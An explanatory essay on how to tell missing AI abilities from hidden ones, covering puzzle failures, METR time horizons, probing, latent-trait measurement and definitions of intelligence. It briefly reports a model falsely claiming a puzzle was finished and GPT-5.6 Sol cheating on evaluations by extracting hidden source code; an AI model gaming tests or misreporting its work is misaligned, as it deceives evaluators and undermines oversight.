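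Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves in the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 in the 12-disk one. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first error should come at about the same move in both. So its error rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, even in the early moves.

Real errors may not be independent, for several reasons. Some moves are harder than others. A mistake in the plan can also spoil a run even if every move is legal. With an odd number of disks, for example, the smallest disk must go first to the destination peg, and with an even number, to the spare peg. A player who gets this wrong but otherwise follows the method builds the whole stack on the wrong peg. One mistake can also lead to others. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made correct moves in the seven-disk puzzle up to move 22, then tried to put disk 5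 on disk 3. It kept making invalid moves for another 40 steps and reported at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token choice explained R1's collapse. Language models usually pick each token partly by chance, so a long answer has many chances to include a bad pick. When the researchers made R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed, and slightly earlier. This rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but not slips in general, because a wrong move can have the highest probability when the model is no longer tracking the disks correctly.

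The river crossing failure more likely reflects a missing method. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong by about the fourth, although it solved 31-move Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly. Compounding errors can't account for that. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the model may never have learned how to solve them.

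### Giving the model the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn they told the model which words to look up, and it had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. Each step was easy, and the model had all the knowledge it needed.

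Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on the first turn. Models that look almost identical on a test of single steps can differ greatly on long tasks because errors compound. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931.

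Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. The growing context caused part of the decline, but the researchers found another cause when they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply.

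So execution is a separate ability, which a model can lack even when it has the method, and which training can improve. It has also improved a lot since the Apple experiments, which used models from early 2025. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra comes close to the maximum on the paper's set of tasks without any written reasoning, with clear gains on puzzles and on problems that need many sequential steps.

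### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system called MAKER. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves.

In each call, MAKER gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and requests one move and the resulting position rather than a long list of moves. The system repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, since these are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It then passes the winning position to the next call.

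Voting on each step can make a flawless run much more likely. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p* and an answer wins once it leads by *k* votes. Even if all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). If *p* is 99.9% and *k* is 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of a flawless run with 20 disks rises from effectively zero to 99.9%.

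Voting works only if the errors are slips. A model that misunderstood some kind of position would give the same wrong answer most of the time, and voting would select it. MAKER's success is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could choose the right next move in every position it met, as long as it had the strategy.

It is much weaker evidence that the model could solve the puzzle. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, much as the invoices were divided into six batches for the model, and the software carried the position from one call to the next. The votes and positions are easier to credit to the model, because it produced everything in them. Only the whole system had the competence to finish 20 disks. A model that wrote the strategy, split the task and set up the voting on its own initiative would have a strong claim to that competence too.

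The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time. A thousand people could likewise each write out a different stretch of the Tower of Hanoi solution without consulting each other, because simple rules give the move at any step. The disk to move at step *m* is one more than the number of times 2 divides *m*, so step 16 moves disk 5 and step 23 moves disk 1, and a similar rule gives the pegs. METR's example of a long task is debugging, since each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

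### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure with a fixed reliability level, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, not the time the model runs. METR times people on most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the times for the rest. It gives each model several attempts at every task and fits a curve to the results.

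In a technical note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a model's horizon at success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore *h*(1/4)^(1/*β*).

If failure came at a constant rate per minute of human work, as in the simple Hanoi calculation, the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5). The measured ratios are lower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which give a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its note implies an 80% horizon of just over an hour, a ratio of about 0.1.

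Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) attributes almost the same two figures, 12 hours and 70 minutes, to GPT-6 Astra, but they are probably Opus 4.6's. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report that Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

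The ratios are low partly because tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed seem to need something it couldn't do in METR's harness, because if failures came only from accumulated slips, most tasks of that length would have had mixed results. An 80% horizon is short partly because tasks that a model always fails become rare only at fairly short lengths.

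The choice of curve is another reason. METR's curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails very short tasks. Models occasionally do fail them, and those failures flatten the curve. When METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If one curve changed both of Opus 4.6's horizons by those maximum amounts, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.3, close to what a constant failure rate predicts.

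The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Opus 4.6 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). So the ratio of 0.1 is weak evidence about how errors accumulate, and the pattern in GPT-5's successes and failures is more informative.

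METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, extending the fitted curve would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. Assuming a constant failure rate, based on the 50% horizon, would give about 10 minutes. Testing which estimate is right would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### Is reliability part of the ability?

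Accounts of ability require reliable success, but they rarely specify how reliable it must be, or whether the requirement applies to each step or to the whole task. The choice between steps and whole tasks matters a great deal when tasks are long, because a model that gets 99.9% of steps right can still solve only 36% of ten-disk puzzles.

One view is that reliability concerns how well a system uses an ability it already has. A pianist who plays a wrong note in a long sonata can still play the piece, and a model that makes an error at move 700 still has the ability to move disks. Voting supports this view, because it makes a model more reliable without further training.

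The rival view fits long tasks better. METR's note mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At the lower error rate, someone who never corrected a mistake would complete 1,023 steps about 0.6% of the time. People still finish jobs with thousands of steps because they notice and fix their mistakes. Someone solving the Tower of Hanoi with wooden disks, for example, can see at once that they are about to put a large disk on a small one. The ability to finish a long job is largely the ability to correct mistakes, so a worker who can't correct them is missing part of the competence. The models in the Apple experiments often lacked this ability. When they failed a puzzle, they tended to fixate on an early wrong solution and use the rest of their tokens on it.

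Neither view settles how much reliability to require, which depends on what counts as success and how much harm a failure would do. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reports that Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Reliability on tidy tasks may also not carry over to real ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work. The extrapolation may explain part of that gap, but METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work.

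A system that finds a correct proof half the time has a valuable ability if a program can check proofs, because it can try again after a failure. But a coding agent can't be trusted with customer records if it damages them half the time, since the originals may be gone before anyone checks.

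## What evidence can separate a missing ability from a hidden one?

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that something hid it. Millière and Rathkopf describe three auxiliary factors that can hide a language model's abilities. The test may require an irrelevant skill, such as interpreting an awkward question. The model may get too little computation. Or another process inside the model may interfere with the one that would have produced the right answer.

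Too little computation is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because a tester can add more without changing anything else. Millière and Rathkopf discuss Huginn, an experimental model that can rework its internal state as many times as the tester chooses before producing a word. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. Huginn favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more, though its weights and the question were the same.

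### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Irrelevant demands are harder to identify. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects. She could ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Or she could calculate each sentence's probability from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, in four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and syntax. Measuring probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The less a question resembled plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

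Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. They were answering the linguist Roni Katzir, who had argued that a language model's failures are always failures of competence because it can't benefit from extra time and resources. That premise is now false, because models that reason before they answer do benefit from them.

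But Hu and Levy's proposal is slightly too simple. In a small trial in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence about 60% of the time when judged by the probabilities it assigned, and 80% of the time when asked. They suspect that a Chinese sentence on its own gave a model optimised for English too little context. If so, measuring probabilities can also impose a demand unrelated to the ability being tested.

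Psychologists have found that test demands unrelated to the ability being measured hurt younger children's performance more than older children's. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For number analogies and trick questions, they compared having the model write an answer with having it choose one from a list. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model directly with measuring the probabilities it assigned. The more demanding format generally lowered scores, and it hurt small models significantly more in every area except the trick questions. They also tested one model on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding format.

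Guessing could produce part of this pattern. A model with no ability will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but almost never write it, so it would show a large gap between the formats even without a hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the results for grammar, where both formats offered two options, or for word prediction, which involved no choice. In those areas, small models seem to contain information that they can't report.

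### Nested grammar, with and without examples

Nested clauses, Chomsky's favourite illustration, have caused a dispute about machines too. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as:

*The keys that the man holds are red.*

The models almost always gave *holds* a higher probability than *hold*. The researchers then added three words:

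*The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.*

When the middle noun was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, the models preferred the wrong verb more than half the time. People had done better than chance on similar sentences in an earlier experiment in Italian.

Lakretz and colleagues measured probabilities, as Hu and Levy recommend, but their comparison of models with people was still unfair. Millière points out that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, whereas the models got only the test sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes how Andrew Lampinen made the comparison fairer by putting either two or eight example sentences before each test sentence. He tested two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, which contained less information than people had been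 given, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every structure. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so Lampinen's result doesn't show that GPT-2 had the competence all along. The improvement between two and eight examples is better evidence of a hidden ability, because the weights stayed the same. But the examples may have taught the models something rather than removed an obstacle, and we can't tell which from scores alone.

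### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The longest-running of these disputes is about letter puzzles. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. In 2023, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that the model could reason by analogy.

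The critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiarity with the alphabet. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) put the letters in a new order, printed that order above each puzzle and tested GPT-3 again. Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used 28 alphabets in which between 2 and 20 letters had moved, as well as others made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse as the alphabets became less familiar.

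Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied for the UCLA team in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count to find the letters' positions, and that language models count badly. For example, *q a h v* may become *q a h m* because *m* comes two places after *v* in the new order. They gave GPT-4 the ability to run code, which it used, without instructions, to look up the letters' positions. It then did about as well as people, solving 40 of 60 puzzles when the relevant letters were next to each other and 30 of 60 when they were two places apart.

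This experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers did more than remove the obstacle they had named. The version with code could write out its reasoning first, while the version without code was told to give only the answer. The improvement might therefore have come from extra computation rather than from help with counting. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could mostly name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, so counting is a poor explanation for failures on puzzles that need only the next letter.

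One detail in Webb and colleagues' results supports them better. In one type of puzzle, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with the letter two places after the last one. It got nine out of ten wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the interval. It got the tenth right after using code to measure the interval.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on grids of digits with one missing, and counting does not explain those results. GPT-4 scored 81% when the gap was in the bottom right corner, where the UCLA team had always put it, and 48% when the gap could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% in the same two conditions. GPT-4 could correctly state where the gap was in all nine positions, so it had not misread the puzzle. Some other demand of the task may have lowered its score, but nobody has identified one. Until someone does, these results count as evidence against GPT-4's competence.

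Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to newer models:

| Model | Letters next to each other | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

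People averaged 51.5% on the harder set. GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the easier set at low reasoning effort, about ten points lower than when it reasoned more.

Language models can now do these puzzles. This doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done them, since GPT-5.4 has different weights, and newer models may have trained on the problems, which had been public for over two years. The low scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen got only 3% of the harder puzzles right when it had to replace an out-of-place letter. Webb and colleagues had found that all ten of GPT-4's mistakes on such puzzles followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the official answer, so their scores can't show whether a model found no rule or another valid one.

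### Successes that mislead

Lewis and Mitchell also looked at a test in which GPT-4 had done well. The model had to decide which of two stories was the better analogy for a third, based on what caused what. In the UCLA team's data, GPT-4 got 16 of 18 right when the correct story came first and 11 of 18 when it came second. In many of the problems, the correct story matched the original almost sentence by sentence and the wrong one didn't, so a model could score well by comparing sentences and ignoring causes.

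Rewording the stories exposes that shortcut, but the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that no behavioural test could expose every shortcut. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit in, say, an hour. Whatever the tester types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with its next line. It would pass any hour-long test just by looking up replies. People had to think of all those replies in advance, and Block concluded that the intelligence on display was theirs. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, so two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and only one of them be intelligent.

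The usual objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. If each line had only ten sensible replies, a conversation of 100 lines could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to doubt that a real chatbot is Block's machine, but it doesn't affect his conclusion about what intelligence is. It also shows why unfamiliar problems are useful evidence. Storage is finite, so a system that keeps succeeding on new problems must be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

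Chen, Grimm and colleagues give a more modest example in *Machine understanding*. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other calculates ½*gt*² and scores 76%, because it ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to conclude that the first program understands more. But if its table covers only whole seconds, it can't answer a question about 2.5 seconds, while the second program can calculate 30.6 metres. The paper recommends deciding first whether a score *is* the understanding or only evidence of it. Someone who thinks it is only evidence has a reason to look inside the program.

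### Looking inside

Looking inside a small network can reveal a competence before any test score does. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 8 + 7 makes 3. The researchers trained a transformer on some of the possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training sums, then developed a general method that treats numbers as rotations around a circle. Even then, its score on new sums stayed low because the memorised answers interfered, and it rose only after further training had removed them.

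This is interference between mechanisms. The network's internal workings show that it already had the method before its scores improved. From the scores alone, it would have looked like Miller and Chomsky's M*, which improves only when it is redesigned, because the scores rose after more training. A later study by Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can contain several methods for the same sums, some more general than others, which may interfere with each other.

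Those networks only did addition, but Wessel (2026) studied small general-purpose models in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. Her experiments bear on whether examples teach a model a rule or bring out an ability it already has. The models had to complete three-word patterns of arbitrary words. In ABA patterns, the last word repeats the first, and in ABB patterns, it repeats the second. Google's Gemma 2-2B completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten.

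Earlier research had traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that each compute attention separately. Some heads convert the words into positions in a pattern, others work out which position comes next, and the rest retrieve the word for that position. Wessel found that the model used much the same heads after one example as after ten, but their effect was up to eight times larger after ten. She then recorded the heads' outputs during a ten-example run and inserted them into a one-example run. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%.

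She also transplanted outputs into prompts with no examples. Replacing the outputs of only 16 of the model's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56%. Without an example, nobody could tell which pattern to follow, so the 1% was not a failure. The transplant determined the pattern. Given the same two words, the model repeated the first if the transplant came from an ABA run and the second if it came from an ABB run.

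A transplant might supply the answer itself, as the prompt containing the hint "57" did. Wessel checked for this by transplanting outputs from runs that used the same rule with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, transplanting the outputs of the heads that work out the next position raised accuracy from about 60% to 83%, whether or not the words matched. The outputs from mismatched runs could not have contained the right word, so they must have conveyed the rule. In Gemma and a third model, mismatched words gave only part of the benefit, which suggests that their heads also carry some information about particular words.

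For these simple patterns, the mechanism for following the rule exists before the model sees any examples, and the examples mostly strengthen its signal. This makes it more plausible that Lampinen's examples also brought out a competence Chinchilla already had, though nobody has done the transplant for nested grammar.

### Information that nothing uses

Some discoveries inside a model are not evidence of competence. A common technique is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact about the text from a model's internal activity. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes on several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On syntax the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked directly, little better than guessing. The paper treats the probe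 as a reliable measure of competence and concludes that the models have far more competence in syntax than their answers show.

That claim goes too far. The probes learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any, which is the same kind of mismatch that made people look better than GPT-2. He et al. did correct for what a probe can learn from random numbers, but passing this check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Chen et al. give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Few people would say she understands the law.

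Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out what more it would take. An internal state represents some feature, he proposes, if four conditions hold:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system is able to use that information.
- Using it enables the system to deal with the feature robustly, so that small changes in circumstances don't matter.
- The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

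A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. For someone who navigates with it, the map represents only the streets. If she could use it only to wipe up spills, it would not represent the streets for her either.

The practical test is to change the internal state and see whether behaviour changes as the state's supposed content predicts. It did in Wessel's experiment, where an ABB transplant produced ABB answers. He et al. did not try this test in their probing study, but one of their results suggests that the information matters. Training models to follow instructions considerably improved their answers to direct questions about grammar but hardly changed the probes' scores. Perhaps the training taught the models to use information they already contained. Confirming this would require altering that information and seeing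 whether the answers got worse.

### Ability as a number

Looking inside is slow, and outsiders can't do it with models whose weights are secret. Latent-trait measurement, which comes from educational testing, infers ability from results alone. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and sets the probability of a right answer at

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))).

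The formula separates performance from competence in the sense that a model's score can change with the difficulty of the questions while its ability stays the same. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2.

An analyst can't observe ability (*θ*) or difficulty (*b*) directly, so they estimate both by finding the values that best fit the record of which test-takers got which questions right. If the difficulties are all on one scale, the analyst can compare models that took different tests. Putting the public and semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 on such a scale would make scores on the two sets comparable.

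METR's time horizons use a curve of this kind. If *h* is a model's 50% horizon and *t* is the time a task takes a person, METR's formula is equivalent to *P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). This is the formula above with ln *h* as the ability, ln *t* as the difficulty, and their difference multiplied by *β*. So a 50% horizon estimates a latent trait, assuming that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes people. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data undermined that assumption.

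Long and colleagues' results also don't fit a single trait, because then the same questions would be hardest for every model. When the letters were two places apart, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst at sorting letters into order, scoring 30%. Kimi-K3 did worst at replacing an out-of-place letter, scoring 48%, and averaged about 93% on the other five tasks, including sorting. A profile of several abilities describes such models better than one number does.

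Hu and Frank's results suggest the same thing. In the formula, the log-odds of success, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), equal *θ* − *b*. If a demanding question format only made every question harder, it would raise *b* and lower the log-odds by the same amount for every model. In the grammar tests, the demanding format lowered the log-odds more for small models. Coping with the format therefore looks like a separate ability, which small models have less of.

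A fitted trait may not be a real competence, because an analyst calculates it entirely from performance, and Block's machine would get a very high *θ*. A trait is more credible if it predicts results on tasks that weren't used to fit it, since it has then captured something stable about the system. A poor fit can also suggest memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers to some hard questions would get those right and miss easier ones.

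However, the formula can't determine which conditions belong to the system. Suppose an analyst fits Astra's results in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. She could give Astra a lower ability in the Standard harness, or keep its ability fixed and treat every game as harder there. Subtracting 2 from *θ* produces the same predictions as adding 2 to every *b*, so Astra's scores alone can't support one description over the other. Running many models in both harnesses would show whether the Standard harness puts them all at the same disadvantage. Even then, she would have to decide on other grounds whether memory was part of the ability she meant to measure.

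## Is working within limits part of being intelligent?

Whether memory is part of the ability depends partly on what intelligence is. Some theorists define intelligence by success alone, however much memory and computing an agent needs. Others define it as a way of coping with too little knowledge, memory and time, so an agent that always had enough would not need intelligence.

### Success in every computable environment

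Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and AI and distilled what they had in common into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen, done and earned so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
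- *μ* is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this description.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

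Υ(*π*) is the agent's universal intelligence. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

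The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, works out all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. The measure itself has the same problem. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe it as computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

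Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. This is fair, but it doesn't justify weighting environments by their simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to simplicity. Complexity also depends on the computer the programs are written for. If one computer needs a 20-bit program to imitate another, switching between them could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to a million. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of computer to matter little for very intelligent agents, but admit that it can change how agents rank and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

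### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Several of the definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected mention limited resources, an addition they consider "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

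The rat is a good argument against counting economical use of resources as intelligence, but it doesn't show that memory is irrelevant. More memory can raise an agent's score even on Legg and Hutter's own measure. They describe an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner can't discover this because its table doesn't record its previous action. An agent whose table goes back two steps can, and it earns a higher score in general. So the amount of memory an agent uses doesn't count in the formula, but every failure caused by having too little lowers its score. Since *π* covers everything between the agent's history and its next action, a model with a short context window is a less intelligent agent than the same model with a long one. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only whether an agent succeeds, not how it works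 inside.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, objects that AIXI basically tries every possibility and picks the best, which people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He adds that every intelligence test he knows of has a stated or implied time limit. I find the first point less convincing than it sounds, since it would be strange to call an agent unintelligent if it always found the best action in every environment. But AIXI is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent with a real computer should do, which is the problem the theory of bounded optimality addresses.

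### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from the traditional ideal of perfect rationality, in which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected value. Real agents can do this only in the simplest environments, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes meanwhile. AI researchers had therefore settled for calculative rationality, in which the agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Russell and Subramanian call this an "in-principle" capacity to do the right thing, which they think is worth little in practice.

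An agent could instead choose which calculations are worth doing, but making that choice also takes time. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by judging programs rather than individual decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

*l*_opt = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over every program *l* in *L*_M.

Here *M* is the machine, *L*_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected value that program *l* achieves on that machine in those environments. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line to the end would run out of time and lose. But a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must get the best results against a given set of opponents. Such a program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody knows which one it is.

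The best program under a limit may not contain the best method. In one of their examples, an agent has three ways to make a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The agent must act at a deadline that is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If it uses only the third method, it has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so the expected value is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it uses only the second, it has a 50% chance, and the expected value is 0.25. Running the first and then the second also gives 0.25, and no order of the three does better. An engineer who began with the most accurate method and tried to speed it up would therefore be starting with a method that the best program doesn't need.

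Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some number *k* such that, on a machine *k* times as fast or with *k* times the memory, its worst results on sufficiently complex problems are at least as good as those of any program on the original machine. They describe such a program as "basically along the right lines". This is close to Miller and Chomsky's idea of a device that needs only more memory, but here *k* measures how much more speed or memory is needed, and Russell and Subramanian would not be happy with a program whose *k* was enormous. They show, for example, how to build a program that copes with deadlines it doesn't know in advance. In the three-method example, this program needs a machine four times as fast to do better than one designed for the particular deadline.

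Bounded optimality has a serious weakness as an account of intelligence. It measures how well a program uses its machine, so even a machine that can run only two programs has at least one that is bounded-optimal, however little that program can do. A huge model that wastes half its computing power may be far from optimal and still be more intelligent than a perfectly designed thermostat. Russell and Subramanian propose the theory as a goal for designing AI rather than as a scale for comparing agents, and they allow that it may prove inadequate. They also proved their results only for very simple agents. An agent that learns is harder to analyse because it may have to keep rewriting its program as the program becomes obsolete.

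### Coping without enough knowledge or time

Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". He breaks this insufficiency into three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to manage its memory and computing power rather than just use them. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open, meaning that nobody restricts what it may be told or asked to do.

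Resources can be limited without being insufficient. A pocket calculator has limited memory but never runs short, because it accepts only problems it can handle. Wang wouldn't call it intelligent. He contrasts intelligence with a fixed ability, which he calls instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability may well work better than intelligence in a stable environment.

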